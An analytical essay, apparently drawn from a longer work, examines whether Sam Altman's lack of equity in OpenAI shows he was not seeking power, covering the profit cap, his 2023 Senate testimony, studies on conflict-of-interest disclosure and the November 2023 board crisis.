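A lower cap would have left more money under the control of the board, whose directors couldn't keep it but could decide how the charity spent it. If OpenAI had become as profitable as its founders hoped, this would have given the directors enormous influence. A low cap would have appealed both to someone who wanted AGI to benefit everyone and to someone who wanted to direct the largest fortune in the world without owning it, so the existence of a cap is weak evidence of its designers' motives.

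The other directors were a better check on Altman's power. They could dismiss him, as they did in November 2023, and he had no shares he could use to outvote them.

### Whether the nonprofit did better with a cap

Defenders of the cap reply that OpenAI couldn't have raised the money as a charity, and that in an ordinary company investors would have received the whole surplus. At the trial, Molo challenged the first claim by pointing out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit." He was probably right about sums of that size, and the $50 million OpenAI got from donors suggests that it couldn't have raised even the original $10 billion as a charity.

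The second part of the reply is weaker. Without a cap, investors would have taken the whole surplus only if the nonprofit owned none of the company. The nonprofit could have held ordinary shares, which would have entitled it to part of every payment to shareholders.

Whether the cap or an ordinary stake is better for the nonprofit depends on how much the company eventually pays out. According to Musk's lawyers, the 2023 agreement gave the nonprofit 2% of profits until outside investors had received all their capped returns, which came to $261 billion. If the nonprofit had instead owned an ordinary 25% stake, a total payout of $261 billion would bring it about $65 billion, against about $5 billion under the cap. The two arrangements would bring it roughly equal amounts if the total were $350 billion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $250 billion from the stake or about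 $740 billion under the cap, provided that the cap had not risen by then.

With the cap, the nonprofit was betting that OpenAI would be extraordinarily successful, and people who believed what OpenAI's founders wrote in 2019 should have wanted it to make that bet. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap with ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with everyone else's, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

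## 2023: Altman tells the Senate he has no equity

Altman's lack of shares came up on 16 May 2023 at a Senate hearing on how to regulate AI, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's profit cap was still in place. Altman testified under oath alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who has long criticized the AI industry's methods.

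### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and he wanted outside experts to check that companies met the standards.

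Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, to laughter, and he offered to recommend other people. Kennedy then asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?"

Altman told Senator Kennedy, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy asked, "Really?" and Altman said yes. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it." Nobody asked about Altman's own finances again that day.

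Kennedy asked only about income, and Altman brought up equity himself. That was sensible, but raising the subject made it more important that his answer be complete. Kennedy's joke about an agent suggests that he saw the arrangement as a bad deal for Altman rather than as admirably selfless.

Altman's finances were relevant because the licensing agency he proposed could affect OpenAI's profits. Later in the hearing, Marcus warned that large companies could use heavy regulation to keep out small ones, and Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. If either happened with the new agency, OpenAI's owners would gain. Altman told another senator that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that startups and open-source projects should have room to work. His lack of shares made that advice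 more credible, although any chief executive has other reasons to want their company to do well.

Nobody asked Altman whether he was seeking power, and he did not say that he wasn't. Senator Cory Booker came closest when he asked whether Altman worried about a few players with the "power to influence Washington". Altman said that this worry was much of the reason for founding OpenAI, and that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He had also told Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge had benefits, because governments would have fewer of them to watch. Both answers were about companies rather than Altman himself. His statement "I'm doing this because I love it" doesn't settle whether he was seeking power either, since someone can love a job partly for the power that comes with it.

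### How people understood the answer

Fox News reported the exchange without drawing any conclusion about Altman's motives. The newsletter The Caffeinated Code, however, wrote that his lack of equity "implies his genuine passion for the job". Another newsletter, The Alignment, ran the item under the heading "Doing it for the love of it !" and reprinted a post by Sheel Mohnot, who wrote "Cool" and said that Altman had "confirmed no equity".

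These writers accepted Altman's explanation that he did the work because he loved it. None of them wrote that he had no interest in power, but their conclusion still went further than the evidence, because ruling out money leaves many possible motives besides love of the work.

Semafor had come closer to the stronger conclusion in March. Reed Albergotti wrote that Musk's quarrel with OpenAI seemed to be more about ego, power and a real wish for AI to arrive safely than about money. He added, "For Altman, it's not about money, either," and described OpenAI as Altman's comeback after his first startup failed. A reader could easily conclude that Musk wanted power and Altman didn't. Albergotti didn't quite write that, and he ended by crediting Altman with "a place in history", which an ambitious person might want far more than money.

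Some people at the hearing also praised Altman's character. Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" because OpenAI was a nonprofit that had capped its investors' returns. He later said he found Altman's values compelling, and contrasted them with his fears about the technology companies that already control so much of people's lives. Booker based his view partly on private conversations with Altman, so the answer about equity can't have been his only reason for praising him.

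Marcus said that Altman's sincerity about the dangers of AI was obvious to someone sitting next to him, and that Altman's values had "become clear today". But he also pointed out that other people could buy a company like OpenAI and do what they liked with it. If so, even someone who judged Altman's motives correctly could infer little from them about what OpenAI might do later.

### What Altman had already made public

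About two months before the hearing, on 24 March, Semafor's Reed Albergotti reported that Altman had taken no shares in the for-profit company OpenAI created in 2019. He credited The Information with reporting this first, and wrote that Altman "does not own even a tiny piece of OpenAI".

That was an overstatement. A week later the New York Times published an interview in which Altman mentioned an exception. According to Robison's summary, Altman had no stake in OpenAI and stood to gain only an "immaterial" fraction of an investment made through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. The indirect interest had therefore been reported six weeks before the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, introduced Altman as a former president of Y Combinator, but no senator asked whether Y Combinator had invested in OpenAI.

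In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), Altman wrote that most of OpenAI's board was independent and that "Independent directors do not hold equity in OpenAI." He did not mention his own lack of shares or his interest through Y Combinator.

In the same statement, Altman wrote that "binding legal commitments" capped profits for investors and employees. He did not mention that OpenAI had already agreed with Microsoft to let the cap rise.

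After the hearing, four senators sent Altman further questions. His replies, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), are dated 22 June. Kennedy asked what Congress should consider when writing AI laws, which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tested for, and what tests a model had to pass before release. None of the four asked about equity, pay or Y Combinator, and Altman didn't raise them.

On the day of those replies, Altman again had to explain why he owned no part of OpenAI, this time on stage at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. According to Robison, he said he had wondered about taking a single share so that he would "never have to answer this question again". Her news report on the event mentions the Y Combinator interest, an exception that Altman left out of his answers to the Senate.

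OpenAI also disclosed the interest on its website, but it is unclear when it first did so. By December 2023 the company was describing it as a "small investment". At the 2026 trial, according to Rude Vulture, a witness from OpenAI's board testified that the disclosure had been on the website "for as long as I can remember", but could not recall when the board itself first heard of the interest. This secondhand account of a vague memory doesn't establish that the disclosure was there when Altman testified on 16 May.

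### Altman's salary

Altman's claim about his pay is easier to check, because American charities must disclose their leaders' pay in public tax filings. His salary was $73,546 in 2022, and Fortune (2025) gives a later figure of $76,001, which appears to be for 2023. It fell to $66,000 in 2024, the latest year available when the 2026 article *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* appeared.

These salaries are very small for the head of a company worth billions of dollars, so Altman was right that OpenAI did not pay him a lot. But they are well above the price of a health insurance policy, so he can't have meant that his pay only just covered one. When he told the New York Times that he earned "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", he seems to have meant the lowest salary that would qualify him for OpenAI's coverage.

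Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money, without limiting the question to OpenAI. Altman was already extremely wealthy from investing in startups, so his "No" was accurate only about his salary. People who knew his history would have understood this, but someone hearing of him for the first time might have thought he was living on modest pay.

The low salary also makes the indirect interest more significant. OpenAI was worth $27 billion in June 2023, so an interest of just 0.01% would have been worth $2.7 million, or about 37 years of Altman's 2022 salary. Altman did not say how large his interest was, but unless it was minuscule, he stood to gain far more from it than from his pay.

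### Whether the statement was true

Altman's statement to the Senate, "I have no equity in OpenAI," was true of shares in his own name. The 2026 article on his outside businesses, though critical of him, confirms that he never received direct equity.

Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI was correct on a strict reading, but it did not cover indirect stakes. He would profit through Y Combinator if the company's value rose. Kennedy had asked about money, which includes gains that reach Altman through a fund.

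In December 2023, Marcus read that OpenAI had agreed to buy chips from a startup in which Altman had a stake, which reminded him of Altman's exchange with Kennedy. In *Not consistently candid*, Marcus wrote that Altman's answer to Kennedy was "only half the truth". He argued that Altman, having run both OpenAI and Y Combinator, must have known about Y Combinator's investment and should have disclosed his interest in it.

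Marcus guessed that the interest was worth at least many tens of millions of dollars at OpenAI's new valuation of $86 billion. He had no figures for its size, so his guess is weak evidence of what Altman stood to gain. The guess is compatible with Altman's description of the interest as "immaterial". A stake of 0.05% would be worth $43 million at that valuation, which is a tiny part of the company but more than most people earn in a lifetime. Whether that is immaterial depends on whether one compares it with OpenAI, Altman's other wealth or his salary.

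Altman may have left out his Y Combinator interest because he thought it too small to mention. The exchange was quick and half-joking, and he had already told the country's best-known newspaper about the interest, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were trying to hide it.

Still, Altman could have mentioned the Y Combinator interest by adding a few words, such as "except a little through an old fund". Kennedy's "Really?" gave him an obvious opening, and he had five more weeks before he sent his written answers. Based on what was public in 2023, his statement was literally true but incomplete, and the omission looks more like carelessness than deceit. That judgment depends on the interest being small and his only one, which is why lawyers questioned him about the testimony in 2026, when more was known about his indirect stakes.

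## 2023: whether giving up shares shows that a leader does not want power

Suppose that Altman's answer to Kennedy had been complete, and that he stood to gain nothing from OpenAI's success. Would that have shown that he wasn't seeking power? The argument that it would runs roughly like this:

1. People who seek power want the rewards that come with it.
2. In a company, the chief reward is shares.
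3. This leader turned down shares.
4. So this leader is probably not seeking power.

Giving up shares is fairly good evidence that a leader does not want power as a way to get rich. It does not rule out that the leader wants power for its own sake, or cares more about something else the job offers than about money.

The claim that Altman turned down shares is the easiest to accept. His co-founders had set aside 11.01% of a company for him in 2017, and he took nothing in 2019. His financial interest through Y Combinator came from an old investment and was not part of his pay. Still, a board can offer shares again later, so turning them down once is a smaller sacrifice than giving them up for good.

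### Why someone might work without getting richer

In March 2023 Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, gave the New York Times two explanations for why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer, both of which Robison repeats. One was that lots of people do this once they have enough money, which Altman probably did, and the other was "that he likes power."

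Both answers could be true, since a person with enough money is free to pursue power. Both also assume that Altman wasn't working for money. Either answer would explain why he has no shares, so we can't use his lack of shares to decide which is right.

Graham had long been impressed by Altman's ability to gain power. Roca News' *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?* reports that he wrote in 2008, when Altman was 23, that if you left Altman among cannibals on a remote island and returned five years later, "he'd be the king". Graham later said that Altman was "extremely good at becoming powerful". These remarks are about talent, and Graham, who advises startups, probably meant them as praise. They are weaker evidence of what Altman wanted. Feedbagel's *Undisclosed Financial Stake* (2026) points out that Graham and Y Combinator have a stake in OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral witness. But it's hard to see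 how telling a newspaper that Altman likes power would have helped that investment.

On 22 June 2023, at the Bloomberg conference where he joked about taking a single share, Altman said, "I still get a lot of selfish benefit from this." Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes more of his answer: he had enough money, and what he wanted more of was "an interesting life, impact; access to be in the conversation". The Miami Herald reported that he also said it is human nature to want to be useful and to work on "something that matters".

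Impact and access are much closer to power than an interesting life is, since plenty of people without any power have interesting lives. Having impact means changing what happens to other people, and having access means being there when important people make decisions. Altman was getting a good deal of access by then. Bloomberg had to rearrange that day's schedule so that he could reach Washington in time for a White House dinner with India's prime minister.

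Someone can want impact for generous reasons, and Altman told the same audience that he thought it would be good to end poverty. But if his account was honest, shares were not the chief reward of running OpenAI for him, and he had kept the rewards he cared about. (In 2026, when an interviewer asked whether he did it for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", according to Dina.)

### What leaders get from control besides money

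Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for benefits that people get from running a company and that its other shareholders don't get. In their 2011 paper on one-dollar salaries, Loureiro and colleagues give examples such as investments the chief executive personally prefers, expensive perks, jobs for relatives and donations to favorite charities. Dinner with a prime minister would also fit the definition.

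The researchers studied why some executives gave up their salaries. They began with 100 chief executives of US companies who, according to a standard database, had earned a dollar or less in some year between 1992 and 2005. They dropped 24 who had served for less than a year. In company filings, they found that 26 of the other 76, about a third, had in fact received money in some other way, such as consulting fees or pay from another firm.

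They compared the remaining 50 companies with 246 others in the same industries. About 30% of the dollar-a-year executives were on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, compared with less than 5% of the comparison group. The dollar-a-year executives owned about 10% of their companies on average, compared with about 3% for the other group, and their companies were about half as likely to have an independent committee setting their pay.

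Loureiro and colleagues concluded that the dollar salary was mostly a way for rich and powerful executives to head off public anger about the other benefits they drew from their companies. They quote Carl Yankowski, who ran the handheld computer maker Palm, calling the dollar salary "good personal marketing that's worth a fortune in publicity". They also quote John Mackey of the grocery chain Whole Foods, who said "I have enough money" to explain cutting his own salary to one dollar in 2006.

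The study shows who gave up a salary and what else they received, but not why, so its conclusion about motive goes further than the data. Mackey may have meant what he said. *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries*, which used a larger sample, found patterns consistent with real sacrifice at companies in crisis. In the 2020 version of their study, Loureiro and colleagues themselves reported that the poor returns were concentrated in companies that were not restructuring and in those with overconfident or entrenched chief executives.

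These executives gave up salary and kept or received shares, while Altman drew a small salary and gave up shares, so the finding that they made up the lost money through shares and options doesn't apply to him. A more relevant finding is that very rich people are much more likely to make this kind of gesture, presumably because the money matters less to them.

### How much a refusal should change our minds

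Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. To use it here, we need to estimate how likely a mission-driven founder would be to decline shares, and how likely a power-seeker would be to do the same. If we write *M* for "mission-driven", *S* for "power-seeking" and *D* for "declines shares", and assume for now that every founder is one or the other, then:

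P(*M* given *D*) = P(*D* given *M*) × P(*M*) / [P(*D* given *M*) × P(*M*) + P(*D* given *S*) × P(*S*)]

Suppose a rich founder is equally likely to be mission-driven or power-seeking, and that a mission-driven founder would decline shares 40% of the time and a power-seeker 30% of the time. If the founder declines, the chance that they are mission-driven is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or 57%, which is barely more than the initial 50%. If a power-seeker would decline only 5% of the time, that chance rises to 89%.

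These numbers are all made up for illustration. The table adds a case in which both types are equally likely to decline and shows what happens if we start out more suspicious.

| Mission-driven founder declines | Power-seeker declines | Chance of being mission-driven, starting from 50% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 25% |

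Only the ratio between the first two columns affects how much we should change our view. That ratio depends mainly on how much power a power-seeker would lose by declining shares. In an ordinary company the loss could be large, because shares carry votes and a founder without them is easier to remove. A figure like 0.05 might be about right in that case, particularly for a founder who isn't rich and has no other way to buy influence.

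Unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI had a nonprofit's board in control. Under the 2019 voting rule, Altman kept his vote on payouts to investors by declining shares. For a rich founder in that position, even 0.3 may be too low.

Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor* gives another reason to raise the power-seeker's figure. It borrows Graham's cannibal island to argue that someone skilled at gaining power would be nice and accommodating until they had enough influence to stop pretending, and it suggests reconsidering Altman's humble Senate testimony in that light. The warning is fair, but if power-seekers and sincere people behave alike at first, then modest behavior is not evidence of either sincerity or a plot, as in the last row of the table.

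The starting point is also open to dispute. A passage reposted on Readwise quotes Sutskever's view that the people who end up in charge of such technology are often "someone who is interested in power, a politician, someone who likes it". Sutskever had come to distrust Altman and may have had him in mind. But the general point is plausible, since people who dislike power seldom compete for such jobs. Anyone who agrees should start with a probability below 50% that a leader does not want power.

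The two-way comparison leaves out founders who mainly want money. When they are included, declining shares can make it more likely that a founder wants power. Suppose a founder is equally likely to want money, power or the success of the mission, and a money-seeker declines shares only 2% of the time. After the founder declines, the chance that they are a money-seeker falls from 33% to about 3%, while the chance that they are mission-driven rises to about 56% and the chance that they are a power-seeker rises to about 42%. Declining shares is good evidence against greed, which makes both other motives more likely. Graham's two answers follow the same logic.

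### The case for leaders without shares

There is a better argument for what Altman did, and most of it doesn't depend on reading his character. Forgoing shares cost him a lot. According to Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, one consulting firm put the median stake of male founders who had raised more than $90 million at around 6.5%. At OpenAI's valuation of $27 billion in June 2023, that would have been worth about $1.8 billion. Money on that scale can pay for political campaigns or new companies, so even a power-seeker would be giving up something useful. (In 2019, of course, nobody knew that the shares would be worth so much.)

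Forgoing shares also removes one motive for putting profit first. Suppose that delaying a new model for safety tests would cut OpenAI's value by 10%. A chief executive with 6.5% of the company would lose about $175 million on paper, while one with no stake would lose nothing directly. Altman had said in Abu Dhabi that he wanted to be "non-conflicted" (Shin, 2023), and in a decision like that he would have been much less conflicted than most founders.

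Research on advice suggests that disclosing shares is a poor substitute for giving them up. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest, in which 147 students played either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away, while the advisers could examine each jar closely before suggesting a value. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high, and only some of the estimators paired with these advisers knew about the conflict.

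| | Adviser paid for accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (not disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested values about $3 above what they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and about $7 above when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was close to the truth only because their large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

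The experiment had a flaw. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the right answer. In a follow-up that Cain describes in a dissertation of the same name, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses, a task they were better at. The advice averaged about $204,000 from advisers paid for accuracy, $236,000 from those with a hidden conflict of interest and $255,000 from those who had to write out their conflict by hand.

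*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. Not every experiment has found that disclosure does harm, but *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that results favorable to disclosure often come from experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

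Moore concluded in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, an article about conflicts of interest in medicine, that "we really ought to look more at eliminating them and not just disclosing them". By that standard, a chief executive who gives up shares before advising Congress has done better than one who keeps and declares them. Altman had reduced his conflict but not eliminated it, because he had an indirect interest.

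The house-price experiment also tested the kind of reassurance Altman gave Kennedy. Some estimators learned that their adviser was paid for accuracy, while others with the same kind of adviser learned nothing about the pay. Cain found no significant difference between the two groups on any measure. Hearing that an adviser has no conflict may therefore persuade people less than one would expect, although students guessing house prices are in a very different position from senators judging a witness. None of these experiments measured whether people thought the adviser wanted power.

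### The case for leaders who own shares

Investors usually see a leader without shares as a problem. They want founders to have "skin in the game", so that a founder who damages the company also loses money. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told Goldman and colleagues that you would typically be concerned if a chief executive's interests weren't aligned in this way. Quartz reported that in September 2024 Altman and OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company's investors were concerned about Altman's lack of shares.

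Investors seem to take a similar view. Danielova and Liao, in *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries*, found that share prices reacted well to announcements of one-dollar salaries when these signaled that the executive's interests would be aligned with those of shareholders. Such executives gave up safe pay and depended on their shares. Altman did nearly the reverse, taking a salary but no shares.

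Shares can also restrain a leader who enjoys power. A chief executive might value the attention from a project at $5 million, even if the project would cost the company $100 million and bring in nothing. An executive who owned 10% of the company would lose $10 million by going ahead, and so would have a reason not to. An executive with no shares would lose no money. If a leader mainly wants impact and a place in history, taking away their shares leaves those motives in place and removes a financial reason to be careful.

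This objection is serious, but it mainly concerns the interests of investors. Shares give a leader a reason to avoid harm that lowers the company's value, but not harm to other people that costs the company nothing. Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, warned in the same article that investors and company leaders may put financial returns ahead of the long-term effects of AI on society. Closer alignment with investors therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for a company that told them its mission came before their returns.

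Large shareholdings can also make founders harder to remove. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. Altman had no such protection, as he pointed out at the Bloomberg conference when the discussion turned to whether the world should trust him. He said it shouldn't trust any one person, and that he had no shares with extra votes. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." The board's ability to fire him was a better answer to worries about his power than his lack of a financial stake.

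## November 2023: a chief executive without shares is dismissed and returns

In June 2023, Altman said that OpenAI's board could fire him and that the board should eventually include "all of humanity", according to Analytics India Magazine. The directors fired him on 17 November, but within five days he was chief executive again and most of them were leaving the board. Looking back on his June remark at Davos in January 2024, Altman said, "The board did that," Fortune (2024) reported.

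On paper, shares gave their holders very little say in who ran OpenAI. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that the venture capital firms that had invested had no board seats and no control. Microsoft could veto changes to the company's structure, but it had no vote on the chief executive. So Altman would have been just as easy to dismiss if he had owned 10% of the company. Brockman, who came to own shares worth billions, lost his board seat the day Altman was dismissed.

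### How the directors got a majority

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders needed a fourth vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever, who owned shares, provided it.

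Sutskever had been thinking about dismissing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified in October 2025 that it had not been feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a form that would delete itself, and he kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He had worked with Altman for almost eight years, and he evidently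 believed that the board could use its power over Altman only if Altman had no warning.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Murati interim chief executive. The board gave no examples in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), but it did mention that its independent directors held no equity, the same credential Altman had offered the Senate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news one minute before the public, according to Fortune (2023).

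According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff. Sutskever said the directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger that would have put the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, in charge of OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He said the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles, which he couldn't identify.

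On Sunday, talks about bringing Altman back collapsed. In a second statement, quoted by The Verge (2026), the board called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". The board replaced Murati, who was trying to get Altman reinstated, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Quartz reports that Altman later told Bloomberg that almost immediately after the firing he was asked to return, and that he "got the most mad" when the board appointed Shear.

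Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, or over 90%, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk by Murati. Sutskever signed too. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board.

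### How a man with no shares prevailed

Altman had no shares, but OpenAI's employees did, and the company was about to let them sell some to outside investors at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. A 0.01% stake would have been worth $8.6 million on paper. If the company collapsed, the sale would fall through and the shares might be worth very little, so employees had a strong financial reason to want the crisis over, whatever they thought of Altman.

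Many of the employees who signed surely wanted him back for his own sake. But we can't tell from the signatures how many people signed out of loyalty, how many were protecting their savings, and how many didn't want to be among the few who refused.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Employees who resigned with nowhere to go would have lost their shares and their jobs, but Microsoft was now promising to hire all of them. Nadella testified that Microsoft expected to spend nearly $25 billion hiring Altman, his leadership team and others, since AI companies pay largely in stock. Fortune (2023) reports that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined Salesforce.

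OpenAI was also "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centers to train and run its models, according to a colleague whom Mathews quotes. Mathews concluded that this working relationship gave Microsoft more leverage than anything else did. Microsoft's investment gave it a reason to step in, but its power to do so came mainly from being able to supply the computers and hire OpenAI's staff.

The directors had acted within the law, but almost nobody supported them. In a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

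Toner's reply was defensible for a charity whose purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company. It was also hard to say to several hundred people whose jobs and savings depended on that company.

Sutskever changed sides for the same reason as the executives. According to CTech, he testified that if he hadn't, "the company would be destroyed". CTech also reports that his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing his shares that weekend, he said he had not. He may well be right about his motives, but he stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

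Bret Taylor, a former Twitter chairman who became OpenAI's chairman after the crisis, testified in 2026 that Altman got his job back because his departure would effectively have ended the company. Taylor was a witness for OpenAI and had joined the board through the settlement, but Murati, who had less reason to favor Altman, gave a similar account. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), but she also said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to help bring him back.

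Ownership mattered in November 2023 because staff wanted to protect the value of their shares, not because shareholders voted. Altman benefited from this even though he owned no shares himself.

### The case that the board's check failed

The directors' one real power over Altman was to dismiss him, and within days of using it, three of the four who had done so lost their seats. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played in court, Altman said that the board had the "legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

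Toner and McCauley testified that the trouble began long before the firing. Toner described a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Associated Press' *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). She had earlier complained that he didn't tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

McCauley said that when she joined in 2018 she was "cautiously optimistic" about a board designed to resist pressure from investors. But the design worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, because a part-time board learns most of what it knows from the chief executive. She came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

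McCauley also said that after the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." If those reports were accurate, the revolt was partly a campaign by the two men the board had just removed. But the reports were secondhand, and a few phone calls alone probably didn't lead more than 700 people to sign a letter.

In court, Altman's lawyer elicited a formal reply to the claim that Altman had beaten the board. The old directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors, so they had taken every step themselves. This is legally correct, and nobody on the staff or at Microsoft could have voted them out. The directors could have refused to resign and let the employees leave. But they couldn't dismiss Altman and still have a company to supervise, so their power was much weaker than the one he had described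 in June.

### The case that the board handled it badly

The other reading is that the directors made a bad decision, or handled a defensible one very badly, and that the people it would have harmed forced them to reverse it.

Much of the evidence for this reading comes from Sutskever. He said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He had not spoken to several of the people his memo named as witnesses, because "it didn't occur to me", and he knew of no other director who had. Some of his claims rested on Murati's word alone, including the claim that Altman had left Y Combinator under pressure for similar behavior, which she had heard from another executive. Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

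The directors also failed to explain themselves. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and said he couldn't get clear answers about the reasons. Even Shear, whom the directors chose to replace Altman, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports. Sutskever, a co-founder who worked with the employees every day, misjudged their reaction. He hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way".

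The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The investigators concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had led to the firing, not concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They also criticized the directors for acting hastily, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond.

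OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed the complaints. Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, had joined the board under the same settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

The summary also vindicated Altman less than it may seem to. A board can dismiss a chief executive even when the person's conduct doesn't require it, and losing trust in what the person says is an ordinary reason to want a new one. Toner and McCauley's testimony fits quite well with the finding that trust broke down, but they disagree with Altman about who was to blame. He attributed the breakdown to misunderstandings.

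Both readings are probably true. The board's mistakes help to explain why it lost so quickly, and a slower dismissal with published reasons might have split the staff. However, the letter is hard to treat as a verdict on the complaints, because the employees had not seen the evidence. Murati had seen it and supplied much of it, and she still wanted Altman back. She and the employees could all judge what his absence would do to the company, and that was enough to reverse the decision whether or not the complaints were justified.

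### What Altman asked for

Altman testified that he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft. Instead he returned to OpenAI, where he had a small salary and no shares. That choice is better evidence that money wasn't his main motive than anything he told the Senate, because he turned down a concrete offer.

Altman's return is as consistent with a wish for power as with devotion to the mission, since he could run OpenAI only by going back. The Mendocino Voice reports that he told the court he had agreed to return on certain conditions, including that the old board be replaced by a stable one that "would work with me". Few chief executives would return to directors who had just fired them, so the demand doesn't show an unusual appetite for control. But it gave him a say in who would supervise him. He also made a concession by coming back without a board seat.

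### The board afterwards

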